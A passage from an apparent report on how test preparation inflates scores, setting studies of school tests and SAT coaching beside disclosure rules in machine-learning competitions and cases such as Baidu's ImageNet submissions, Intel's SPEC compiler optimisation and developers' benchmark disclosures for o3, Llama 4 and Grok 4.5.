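### State tests against a national test

Researchers can avoid the problem of consent by using an existing independent test, such as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a sample of pupils across the US. Schools have little reason to prepare for it, because it gives no scores for individual pupils or schools, and each pupil answers only some of its questions.

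Texas used scores on its state test, the TAAS, to help evaluate teachers and to decide whether students could graduate. The scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP, measuring both in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores on TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the rest of the country.

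The gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, it was about twice as large on NAEP as on TAAS. Part of the difference could come from TAAS being too easy, since pupils who get nearly everything right have little room to improve. Texas published its TAAS questions after each test and used new ones every year, but the new questions closely resembled the old ones, so schools had plenty of useful practice material.

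Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others (the correlations between school averages were 0.71 to 0.88). But those averages were almost unrelated to the schools' TAAS averages (−0.07 to 0.21). One would expect this pattern if some schools prepared for TAAS much more intensively than others. But the 20 schools were all in one part of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

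A difference in trends doesn't prove that the state test is wrong. TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP did not, so Texas pupils may have learned things that NAEP missed. But Klein and colleagues question whether reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas. Some of the progress was real, because fourth graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose much faster in Texas than nationally, though less than their scores on TAAS.

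Kentucky shows a similar mixture of inflation and real improvement. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* examined whether large gains on the state's test reflected learning, and Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found inflation and unwanted test preparation. Teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills, according to Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. But Kentucky's NAEP reading scores also rose between 1994 and 1998. Critics suspected that the state had excluded too many pupils with disabilities from the later test. A researcher checked how similar pupils had done on the state's own test and concluded that the NAEP gain was as large as first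 reported, according to Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*. An auditor who finds inflation therefore shouldn't assume that the whole gain is false.

### What coaching adds to an SAT score

In the 1990s, the SAT, a US college admissions test, had verbal and mathematics sections, each scored from 200 to 800. The coaching companies Kaplan and the Princeton Review said at the time that their students gained more than 100 points on average. But many students improve when they retake a test, and those who pay for coaching tend to be wealthier and more motivated. The effect of coaching is only the part of the gain that students would not have made without coaching.

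In the late 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, investigated the companies' claims. Its 1979 analysis put the effect of coaching at 20 to 30 points per section at the most effective school it studied. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT, then reanalysed the data in *The Effectiveness of Coaching for the SAT* (1980), which allowed for the possibility that coached students were already improving faster than others. It estimated effects of about 11 points for verbal and 30 for mathematics, so only the verbal estimate shrank.

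*Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) used national survey data on more than 4,000 test takers, about 500 of them coached. Its methods gave combined effects of 21 to 34 points, far below the advertised gains. Individual results varied widely. Education Week (1998) reported that 12% of coached students gained at least 100 points on the verbal section, compared with 8% of uncoached students. Scores stayed the same or fell for 36% of coached students.

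Much of this research came from organisations with an interest in the SAT's reputation, but Briggs (2001) had no tie to testing or coaching companies. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* used government survey data on about 3,500 students who had taken both the SAT and the PSAT, a similar test taken earlier. Its averages imply that coached students gained a total of roughly 85 points between the two tests, but their advantage over uncoached students with the same PSAT scores was 33 points. That advantage fell to 22 after Briggs adjusted for family background and school record, and to 21 after he also adjusted for motivation and other preparation. A company that advertised the full 85 points as the effect of coaching would have overstated it about fourfold.

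Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, repeated the work with a later group of students. They used propensity score matching, which estimates each student's probability of getting coached and compares coached and uncoached students with similar probabilities. Before coaching, the coached group led by 23 points in mathematics and 16 in verbal on the PSAT. Matching and ordinary regression gave similar estimates of the coaching effect, and only the mathematics effect was statistically significant.

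| Estimate of the coaching effect | Verbal, points | Mathematics, points |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, most effective school | 20–30 | 20–30 |
| ETS, allowing for faster improvement | 11 | 30 |
| Powers and Rock | 6–12 | 13–26 |
| Briggs, adjusting for PSAT score only | 14 | 19 |
| Briggs, all adjustments | 6 | 15 |
| Domingue and Briggs | 6–9 | 11–15 |

None of these methods can adjust for unmeasured differences between students, such as motivation. Random assignment avoids that problem, and the few experiments also found modest effects. Evans and Pike (1973) estimated a gain of about 25 points from seven weeks of Saturday classes aimed at particular kinds of mathematics question. Alderman and Powers (1980) found gains of 4 to 16 verbal points from preparation programmes in secondary schools. FairTest's *Study: SAT Coaching Raises Scores* describes a larger gain, of 73 points in mathematics for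 a coached class against 13 for a control group, but the samples were small.

Coaching has a small average effect on SAT scores but can have a larger one on other tests. When the GRE, a graduate admissions test, introduced an analytical section with unfamiliar kinds of question, Powers and Swinton (1984) mailed practice materials to a random selection of test takers. About four hours of self-study raised their scores by about 53 points on a 200–800 scale. The GRE's board removed the two most coachable kinds of question. How much practice raises scores depends partly on the question format, so an evaluator can measure the effect for each format before relying on a test.

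### Where to draw the line

Mehrens and Kaminski (1989) arranged test preparation on a scale from general teaching to practice on the test itself. Popham judged five common practices by two standards, professional ethics and educational defensibility. Professional ethics rules out theft, cheating, lying and breaches of test security. Educational defensibility rules out any practice that raises scores without also raising mastery of the content domain. The table places Popham's verdicts beside the closest points on the 1989 scale, as Mehrens describes it.

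| Practice | Mehrens and Kaminski | Popham |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching the district's objectives without reference to the test | Always ethical | Not judged |
| Teaching general test-taking skills | Usually considered ethical | Appropriate, if brief |
| Teaching objectives drawn from several standardised tests | Depends on the inference | Not judged |
| Teaching the content of this test | Depends on the inference | Appropriate, if question formats vary |
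| Teaching that content only in the test's format | Depends on the inference | Inappropriate |
| Practising on a parallel or earlier form | Never ethical (parallel form) | Inappropriate |
| Practising on the test itself | Never ethical | Inappropriate, and cheating |

Mehrens and Popham disagree about whether teachers may match their lessons to the objectives of one particular test. Mehrens thinks this is unacceptable for most purposes, because people usually want to know about a broader domain. Popham allows it if pupils meet the content in several formats. A pupil who has only seen subtraction problems in vertical columns may not be able to solve one written in a row or told as a story.

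Haladyna, Nolen and Haas (1991) set a stricter standard. They used the term "test score pollution" for anything that changes scores without a matching change in what the test is meant to measure. They accepted teaching test-taking skills and motivating pupils, but judged it unethical to build a curriculum around a test's content or to practise on similar items. Their harshest category covered presenting actual test items and sending weak pupils away on test day. The last practice shows that people can distort a result without any training, by choosing which scores to count.

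Teachers did not share these views. Popham surveyed 172 educators and school board members at workshops. Depending on the group, 52% to 83% approved of practising only in the test's format, and in one group 36% approved of practice with items copied from the current test. Moore (1994), in *Appropriate Test Preparation*, also found no consensus on what counts as appropriate. Readers would therefore learn very little from a developer's assurance that its preparation was "appropriate" unless the developer also described what it did.

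Some rules call for evidence instead. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three US professional associations publish jointly, anyone who claims that practice and coaching have essentially no effect on a test should document how much performance changes with them. According to Ho and Polikoff, the *Standards* also explicitly call for efforts to anticipate, document and minimise the unintended harms of using tests for accountability. Ohio has put something close to Popham's second standard into law. As Education Next's *Cheating to the Test* explains, educators there may not use a practice that raises scores on a specific test without raising achievement on other measures of the same content, and those who do can lose their jobs or licences. The Ohio wording is especially useful because such a practice can be identified by checking whether achievement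 also rises on another test.

### The case for practice

A pupil who knows the material can still lose marks by misunderstanding the instructions or running out of time. Practice with the test's format then makes the score more accurate. Samuel Messick, a researcher at ETS, distinguished this from two other ways preparation can raise scores. Some preparation teaches the skill itself, so the score still reflects what the pupil can do. Learning tricks that exploit flaws in the test makes the score overstate the pupil's skill.

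Some experimental evidence supports the benefit of familiarity. In 1985 Donald Powers compared ten groups of GRE test takers who had been randomly assigned different preparation for the new analytical section. Scores matched undergraduate grades more closely in the groups that spent more time preparing, and the correlation between preparation time and the strength of this match was 0.70. Ten groups is a small number, but if practice had only added noise or tricks, one would expect the match to weaken with more preparation.

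Read literally, Popham's second standard would forbid a lesson on how to allocate time, because the lesson raises scores without teaching any more of the content. Yet Popham approves of such lessons because they let scores reflect what pupils know. A better version of the standard would judge preparation by whether it makes the score a more or less accurate measure of the skill.

Fairness also depends on who gets the practice. In the late 1990s, commercial SAT courses cost about $800, so students who could not afford one might be at a disadvantage even if the courses made other students' scores more accurate. To help every candidate become familiar with the test, the College Board, which owns the SAT, gave them all a booklet with advice and a full practice test. In a randomised trial, the booklet reduced anxiety and raised mathematics scores by about 8 points. Train-before-test applies the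 same reasoning to models by giving them all equal practice.

### Applying Popham's standards to a model

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and then reports its MMLU score. If the questions include no MMLU test items, the developer has not stolen or copied the test. Popham adds that a practice borders on the unethical if it would discredit the profession once the public heard of it. A developer can avoid this problem by describing the training openly. Hiding the training because disclosure would make the score look less impressive is harder to defend.

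It is less clear that the training is defensible. Popham would compare the rise in the score with the rise in the knowledge MMLU is meant to measure. Much of newer models' lead on MMLU seems to have come from skill at multiple choice, so the training looks like the same-format practice that Popham rejects. But such practice also lifted some older models well above chance, so their earlier scores had probably understated what they knew. The training is defensible as a way to make a model familiar with the format, provided that the developer reports it and readers compare the model only with others that had similar practice. The higher score should not be taken as evidence that the model has learned more about law or medicine. Practice in several formats would come closer to what Popham recommends.

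The comparison with schools doesn't hold for the amount of practice. Messick and Jungeblut (1981) found that SAT gains grew with hours of coaching, and concluded that the gains companies advertised would take something close to full-time schooling. A pupil's limited time therefore restricts how much coaching can inflate a score. A model can train on hundreds of thousands of practice problems, so the small effects of SAT coaching don't show how far a benchmark score might rise. Test practice also takes time from a teacher's other lessons, whereas a developer can often add practice without giving up the rest of the training.

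Coaching companies and AI developers differ even more in how much of the preparation they control. A coached student gained most of their knowledge over years in schools that the coaching company didn't run. A developer chooses everything its model trains on, including material that looks like general education but was selected to raise a benchmark score. Researchers could also study SAT preparation without relying on the coaching companies, by surveying students and reading their school transcripts. A model has no such independent record, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of its training unless the training data is public.

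## How machine-learning competitions separate entries by training data

Organizers of machine-learning competitions also depend on entrants' accounts of their training, but unlike most outsiders, they can set conditions for entry. Some limit the training data or put differently trained entries on separate tracks. Others allow any training data but require entrants to declare it, or ban tuning that helps only on the test. Hardware benchmarks, where companies tune compilers and chips rather than models, have the most detailed bans.

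### Separate conditions and tracks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated speaker recognition systems since 1996. In each trial, a system estimates how much more likely it is that a recording comes from a particular person than from someone else. For its 2018 evaluation, NIST defined the training condition as "the amount of data/resources used to build" a system. Every entrant had to take part under a fixed condition, which limited what the system could train on, and could also enter an open condition without that limit.

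If two systems trained on the same data get different scores, the difference comes from the teams' methods. If one team uses the same method under both conditions, the difference in its scores shows how much the extra data helped. Neither comparison is possible when a competition has only an open condition, as NIST's 2020 telephone-speech challenge did. A reader of such a leaderboard can identify the best system but can't tell whether its makers had better ideas or better data.

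The yearly translation contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has a constrained and an unconstrained track, and the rules for the constrained track changed in 2026. In the 2025 contest, constrained systems could use only publicly available training data and models, according to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They could have at most 20 billion parameters, and entrants had to release the weights. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) kept the parameter limit and the release requirement but dropped the restriction on data. Constrained entrants are now "allowed to use any training data, models, and frameworks" that let them release the weights, at least for non-commercial use. They can also train a small model on the output of a much larger one.

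The track now guarantees that other people can download the system and test it themselves. A reader who remembers the old definition might wrongly assume that two constrained systems learned from similar data. WMT still fixes the training material in a smaller contest on shrinking language models, where constrained entrants all compress the same model using "a predefined pool of data".

Entrants to either track of the main contest must fill in a questionnaire about their model and submit a paper. The paper must state which tools and training sets the team used, and how its data and methods differ from the usual ones. The unconstrained track has no other requirements, and closed systems such as GPT belong there. To guard against leaked test items, the organisers released the 2026 test documents on 18 June and gave entrants two weeks to return translations. They also recommend past test sets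 as development material, so a high rank shows skill at WMT's kind of translation after practice on it.

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast hardware and software run AI models. Its closed division requires every entrant to use the same model, so nobody can win by training one that suits the test better. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes this as an "apples-to-apples" comparison of products. The open division allows other models and sets no minimum accuracy, but entrants must still measure accuracy on the official dataset.

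MLPerf also controls how companies quote their results. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares two results to identify, in the main text, table or figure, any difference in division or in whether MLCommons has verified them. A company therefore can't enter the less demanding division and then advertise its score as if it came from the stricter one. Most AI benchmarks have no such rule, so a developer can chart a specially trained model's score beside that of a rival model without that training, and not say so.

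### Declaring outside data

Prize competitions usually supply a training set, and entrants often want to add their own data. DrivenData, a company that runs such competitions, has allowed outside data that is "freely and publicly available to all Participants" under a permissive licence. Entrants must also share the data, and any pre-trained models they use, in the competition's forum. Kaggle, the best-known platform, has similar rules on sharing. According to rules reproduced by HeroX, entrants in a Kaggle competition held by the trading firm Optiver could not share code or data privately with other teams but could post it for everyone.

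These rules make the contest fair by requiring an entrant who finds a useful dataset to let every rival use it, so a win is more likely to reflect skill than access to data. A company whose data is its main asset would lose a lot by complying. In another competition, DrivenData let entrants keep outside data private as long as they could share it with the organisers, who needed it to verify the results independently.

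Public data can still make a test unreliable if it overlaps with the test set. In the *COVID-19 Retweet Prediction Challenge Forum* (2020), an entrant pointed out that a public collection of tweets might do so, and asked whether the organisers should require people to release extra data in advance, as Kaggle does. Advance release gives everyone time to look for overlaps, whereas a declaration made after the contest can only help explain a suspicious result.

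Some organisers can check an entrant's declaration by retraining the model. In *External Data*, a thread on the AIcrowd forum, an organiser told an entrant that public outside data was allowed, but that the organisers had to be able to reproduce the entry, "including re-training it". If an entrant had left an important dataset out of the declaration, the retrained model would probably score lower than the original. This is the strongest check in any of these rules, and it works because the models are small enough to retrain and the entrants want the prize.

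### The "zero-shot" label on a leaderboard

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks models that turn text into embeddings. It neither limits training data nor makes entrants hand it over. Instead, an entrant adds a description of the model to a public repository, with details such as its size, languages and training datasets, as Sentence Transformers' *Evaluation with MTEB* explains. The leaderboard then shows what share of the benchmark's tasks the model had not trained on. If a benchmark has 40 tasks and a model trained on the datasets behind 10 of them, it is 75% zero-shot. (Elsewhere in AI, "zero-shot" usually means that the model saw no worked examples in its instructions.)

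*Maintaining MTEB* (2025) presents this measure as part of keeping a benchmark useful over time, along with checks on dataset quality. The label takes entrants very little effort and puts the information beside the score, where people choosing a model will see it. Readers can also compare two models more fairly by looking only at the tasks on which neither was trained.

The zero-shot percentage counts tasks and does not estimate score inflation, so a figure of 75% does not justify cutting a model's score by a quarter. Because it relies on named datasets, it also misses less direct preparation, such as training on rewritten test items or choosing a data mixture by its MTEB score.

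The label also depends on developers declaring their training data honestly and completely. A developer who lists everything may look worse than a rival who lists nothing, unless the leaderboard marks missing information as "unknown" instead of assuming that the model had no task-specific training.

Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing different tasks. *MMTEB* (2025), which expanded the benchmark to many more languages, also introduced a zero-shot benchmark for English. It produces a similar ranking to the full-scale version with only 2% of the documents, so it takes much less compute to run. It will stop being zero-shot once developers start training on its tasks too.

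### Bans on tuning to the test

MLPerf's rules are meant to stop entrants from exploiting the test even when they use the right model. The *Inference rules* require a valid entry to be equivalent to a standard version of the benchmark, and they forbid software that recognises the benchmark and behaves differently because of it. According to MLPerf, entrants must provide source code for inspection, and a committee oversees the review of results. The *Submission Guidelines* also require two or three extra compliance runs in the closed division, each at least ten minutes long for every way of running the benchmark, but none in the open division.

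The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit, has more detailed rules. Its CPU benchmarks measure how fast a computer runs programs drawn from real applications. SPEC (2026) released the current version, which has 52 benchmarks, in May. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, and the tester uses a compiler to translate them into instructions for the processor. A good compiler makes most programs faster, but compiler makers can also study a benchmark and add a trick that speeds up only that program, much as a developer can train a model for one test.

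SPEC's term for such a trick is a "benchmark special". In its 2026 rules, SPEC defines this as a method "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" that would not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. Two objective tests help to decide doubtful cases:

- A method is a benchmark special if it recognises the benchmark by something like its name, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark.
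- A method is not a benchmark special if it speeds up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75%. Testers compare the median of ten runs with the method switched on and ten with it switched off.

If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC turns to a list of less precise signs, such as whether the method's conditions are too specific to occur in ordinary programs. Like Ohio's rule for teachers, the test of real-world code checks whether the preparation helps anywhere else. It also isolates the method's effect by changing nothing else. The equivalent for a language model would be to train copies with and without the practice material and compare them on an audit benchmark. But the low threshold makes the rule lenient. A method that made a benchmark 50% faster could pass by making one other program 2% faster, as long as it did not meet the first test.

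The rules also allow much indirect tuning. Testers may try many combinations of compiler settings on the benchmarks and keep the fastest, just as AI developers try many data mixtures. SPEC therefore separates two kinds of score. The tester must build all the benchmarks in a suite with a common set of optimisations for a "base" score, but can choose different ones for each benchmark for a "peak" score. Peak scores are optional, but a tester who reports one must also report the base score. A buyer who doesn't plan to tune every program can therefore ignore the peak score, and anyone can see how much the individual tuning added.

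SPEC relies on disclosure and rivalry rather than an independent auditor, and it openly assumes that testers are honest. A result is invalid without a file explaining the settings used, in enough detail for a technical reader to judge whether to use them too. If someone publicises a result, any SPEC member can request the full record of the run, and the tester has ten working days to make it available. Many members sell competing products, so they have the expertise and the motive to look for tricks.

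### Baidu's submissions to the ImageNet server

The annual ImageNet contest kept its test answers on a server. Entrants submitted their programs' predictions and got back a score. They could submit at most twice a week, because each score reveals a little about the test.

On 11 May 2015, the Chinese search company Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58%. Google had reported 4.8% and Microsoft 4.94% in February, and people make errors about 5.1% of the time, according to AIwire (2015). On 14 May, the contest's organisers noticed irregularities in the use of their server, and they contacted the team on 17 May. On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that a group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit, but did not name the group.

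On 2 June 2015, the ImageNet organisers reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 over that period. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

The organisers explained that the extra submissions could have let the team pick the best of many similar versions by test score and use the test to decide what to develop next. Neither required training on the test images. For a rough estimate of the gain from picking the best version, suppose that 200 unrelated programs all have a true error rate of 4.7%. On ImageNet's 100,000 test images, chance would spread their measured rates with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, so the luckiest program's measured rate would be about 0.18 points below its true rate. Baidu's lead over Google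 was 0.22 points. Luck would have helped Baidu less than in this example because its versions were very similar to each other, but choosing what to develop by test score could have added to its advantage.

On 22 May, the organisers told the Baidu team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's. They also asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months, a request that news reports described as a ban. The organisers were also concerned about any later Baidu entry that built on these results, since the team could not unlearn what it had learned from the test.

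The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for what the team called a mistake. Baidu then held an inquiry and told staff that Wu had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, according to a reposted letter from Baidu. The company dismissed Wu, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The organisers could establish the facts without Baidu's help because the evidence was in their own server's records. If the team had trained on similar images from elsewhere, the organisers would have found nothing unusual in those records.

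### SPEC's ruling on an Intel compiler

In early 2024, SPEC added a note to more than 2,000 published results for its CPU 2017 benchmarks, a count that later rose to more than 2,600. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the notes in February. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, the affected results used versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's oneAPI compiler, and most were for servers with Intel's "Sapphire Rapids" processors.

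One affected record, SPEC (2022), is for a server that the manufacturer Supermicro tested in November 2022. SPEC published the result in January 2023 and added a note with its ruling a year later. In the note, SPEC wrote that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one benchmark, a document-conversion program called xalancbmk, and that the resulting transformation had "narrow applicability". The rules in force at the time (SPEC, 2020) required optimisations to help a class of programs larger than the benchmarks themselves, though SPEC acknowledged in them that legitimate and benchmark-specific optimisations are sometimes hard to tell apart.

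The optimisation raised overall scores by an estimated 9% on the suite that measures speed and 4% on the one that measures throughput, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. Each overall score is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, and the optimisation affected only one of them. That benchmark had to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise the mean by 9%, and about 1.5 times as fast to raise it by 4% (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). A modest rise in an average can hide a large rise on one item, which is a good reason to publish the separate results.

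Outsiders can see the effect in those separate results. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected server with one that had a newer, slightly faster processor and a newer compiler without the optimisation. The newer server did better on nine of the ten benchmarks but much worse on xalancbmk. The servers came from different manufacturers, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason why only that benchmark would get slower.

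SPEC decided to stop publishing results obtained with the optimisation. It kept the old results in its database for historical reference, with the note attached, although news reports said it had "invalidated" them. By then Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler, and companies had been able to quote the scores for a year or more. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* attributes the discovery to an internal audit at SPEC, but SPEC did not explain in its note how it found the problem.

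The notes are attached to results from manufacturers such as Supermicro, which had used Intel's compiler. A tester could have disclosed every setting correctly without knowing about the trick inside the compiler. Similarly, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model can describe its own training in full without knowing whether the original developer had trained the model for the benchmark.

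### Costs, conclusions and detection

The table compares the rules. The conclusions in the third column hold only if entrants comply.

| Rule | Cost to an entrant | What a reader can conclude | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's fixed condition | Gives up other training data | Better scores come from better methods | Someone repeats the training |
| WMT's constrained track, 2026 | Releases the weights of a small model | The system works at that size, and others can test it | Others test the weights |
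| MLPerf's closed division | Uses a set model, provides code, does extra runs | Faster results come from hardware and software | Reviewers inspect the code or a compliance run fails |
| DrivenData's public-data rule | Gives rivals its outside data | No one won with private data | Organisers retrain the model |
| MTEB's zero-shot label | Lists its training datasets | The model had practised some of the tasks and not others | Someone inspects the training data, if it is public |
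| SPEC's ban on benchmark specials | Discloses its methods and gives up narrow ones | Speed gains extend to other programs | Rivals examine the records or SPEC investigates |
| ImageNet's submission limit | Gets fewer scores from the test | No entrant had extra chances to tune to the test | Organisers check server records |

The rules that support the strongest conclusions are mostly the hardest for entrants to follow. When every entrant must use the same training set, differences in data can't explain differences in scores, but the rule also excludes any system whose makers can't or won't retrain it. MTEB's label excludes almost nobody but gives readers much weaker evidence. The submission limit is an exception, because entrants can follow it easily and organisers can enforce it from their own records. But it restricts only tuning through the server, and only while the test answers stay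 secret.

### What could work when training data is secret

Competition organisers can't use a fixed training condition or check declarations by retraining when the training data is secret and they couldn't afford to retrain the models. Developers of leading models don't need the prize, so they would stay away from a competition that made them publish their data. MLPerf's reviewers can read the code that runs a model, but they can't tell from it what the model was trained on.

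A version of the zero-shot label could still work. A developer can declare whether it trained on a benchmark's training split without revealing anything else about its data. An honest declaration might be wrong, since test items can enter the training data unnoticed, as ZebraLogic's did with Olmo 3. It would still be more useful than no declaration, because a developer who signs a specific statement has something to lose if a leak or a later audit contradicts it.

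SPEC's system of base and peak scores would also work for AI evaluations. A developer could report one score from a version of the model that hadn't practiced for the benchmark and another from a version that had. For a very large model, the developer might have to estimate the first score from smaller training runs. SPEC accepts estimated performance scores as long as the tester marks them as estimates wherever they appear, and AI developers could do the same.

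Submission limits don't depend on the developer's cooperation, but they require a held-out set. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public, a developer can run it privately thousands of times, and the organisers will have no record of the attempts. Even with a held-out set, the organisers have to count all of a company's versions and accounts towards one limit. Baidu's team got around its limit by opening more accounts.

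Penalties are harder to transfer. ImageNet's organisers could exclude Baidu because they controlled the server, but an AI developer that loses its place on a leaderboard can still publish scores on its own website. SPEC's licence addresses this by requiring that every result a user makes public, wherever it appears, either follow the rules or be clearly labelled as an estimate. The owner of a new AI benchmark could similarly use its licence to require a disclosure statement with every published score. It is too late to do this for tests such as MMLU, whose questions anyone can already download.

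## What a developer should disclose

Between 2024 and 2026, several developers disclosed some details of how they had trained a model for a test, or of their access to the test, but left out facts that readers needed to interpret the score. Those omissions are a good guide to what a disclosure statement should contain.

### OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 together with ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs ARC-AGI. ARC Prize had tested a preview version on 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with 6 sampled answers per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%.

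According to the announcement, OpenAI had told ARC Prize that it trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, but had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score came from the training. OpenAI staff later wrote online that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they had not fine-tuned the finished model for the benchmark. Their statements left open whether the puzzles had been used as reinforcement-learning exercises and how many times the model had attempted them.

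OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the version of o3 released in April 2025 directly on ARC-AGI. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that this version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize did not count that result because those seemed to be the easier ones.

The 23-point gap between 75.7% and 53% doesn't measure how much training on the puzzles helped, because the released o3 also differed in other ways. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and products, and it could also process images. It had less compute available during the test, and it had probably been exposed to some ARC-AGI material indirectly, since the puzzles are public. The scores do suggest that direct training doesn't explain the whole rise from 5%, because a model without it still solved about half of the puzzles.

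People disagreed about whether the December score needed a caveat. Those who thought it didn't pointed out that ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for systems to train on, and that earlier leaders had trained on them much more intensively. By then, a combination of entries to a Kaggle competition could score 81% on a private set. Those who wanted a caveat replied that viewers were comparing o3 with general models such as GPT-4o, which, as far as anyone knew, had not been trained on the puzzles in this way. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, argued that nobody would know exactly what the advance was without considerable outside scrutiny.

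Both sides are partly right, because they were judging different claims. The training broke no rule, and the score is a sound measure of what the model could do after practising on the public puzzles. It is weaker evidence for ARC Prize's conclusion that o3 could adapt "to tasks it has never encountered before". OpenAI could easily have added an asterisk to the score, and a second score from a version without the practice would have done much to settle the argument.

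The one fact that OpenAI disclosed became less clear when ARC Prize repeated it. In December, ARC Prize wrote that the training had used 75% of the "Public Training set", but in April it wrote 75% of the "ARC-AGI-1 dataset". The full dataset also includes 400 public evaluation puzzles, on which the preview had scored 82.8% and 91.5%. If the April wording were literally correct, some of those puzzles must have been in the training data, and the two scores would be contaminated. The wording was probably just loose, but giving the name of the split and the number of puzzles would have ruled out the literal reading.

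### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI did not disclose in the announcement who had access to the problems. In January 2025, Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but a 50-question holdout set.

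The FrontierMath paper came out in November 2024, but its authors first thanked OpenAI for its support in the 20 December version, as the forum user bruce noted in *bruce's Shortform*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. They had agreed to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu conceded that the group should have pushed harder for permission to be open about the partnership.

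OpenAI promised Epoch AI, but only verbally, that it would not train on the problems, according to Epoch AI's reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. OpenAI also stated that it had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o3. Outsiders could not check either statement. Testing o3 on the holdout set was the obvious check, but Epoch AI was still writing that set. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician acknowledging that OpenAI had the dataset and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% result.

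None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. But a promise not to train on a test covers only part of the risk. A developer with the questions and answers can also use test scores to choose between versions of its model, as Baidu's team could, and outsiders would not see it.

### Llama 4 on LMArena and Grok 4.5 on CursorBench

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a high place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that place, not the version people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers missed it, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Readers never learned what Meta had trained the experimental version on. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s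 dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, cites the episode as a sign that Meta had "juiced some benchmarks", an accusation that a plainer label might have prevented.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool and runs a test of coding agents called CursorBench, trained the model Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In July 2026, it disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, though Cursor wrote that the "exact impact is unclear". Cursor therefore left CursorBench out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

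Cursor did well to volunteer this disclosure at launch, name the material and say which test it affected. But it did not handle the score consistently. Its product page, *Grok 4.5*, includes CursorBench among the model's results. On the leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2, Cursor marked Grok 4.5 with an asterisk and repeated the explanation below the table. At high effort, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% at $1.51 per task and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored the same at $3.91, so a buyer who missed the asterisk would have thought Grok 4.5 was a bargain.

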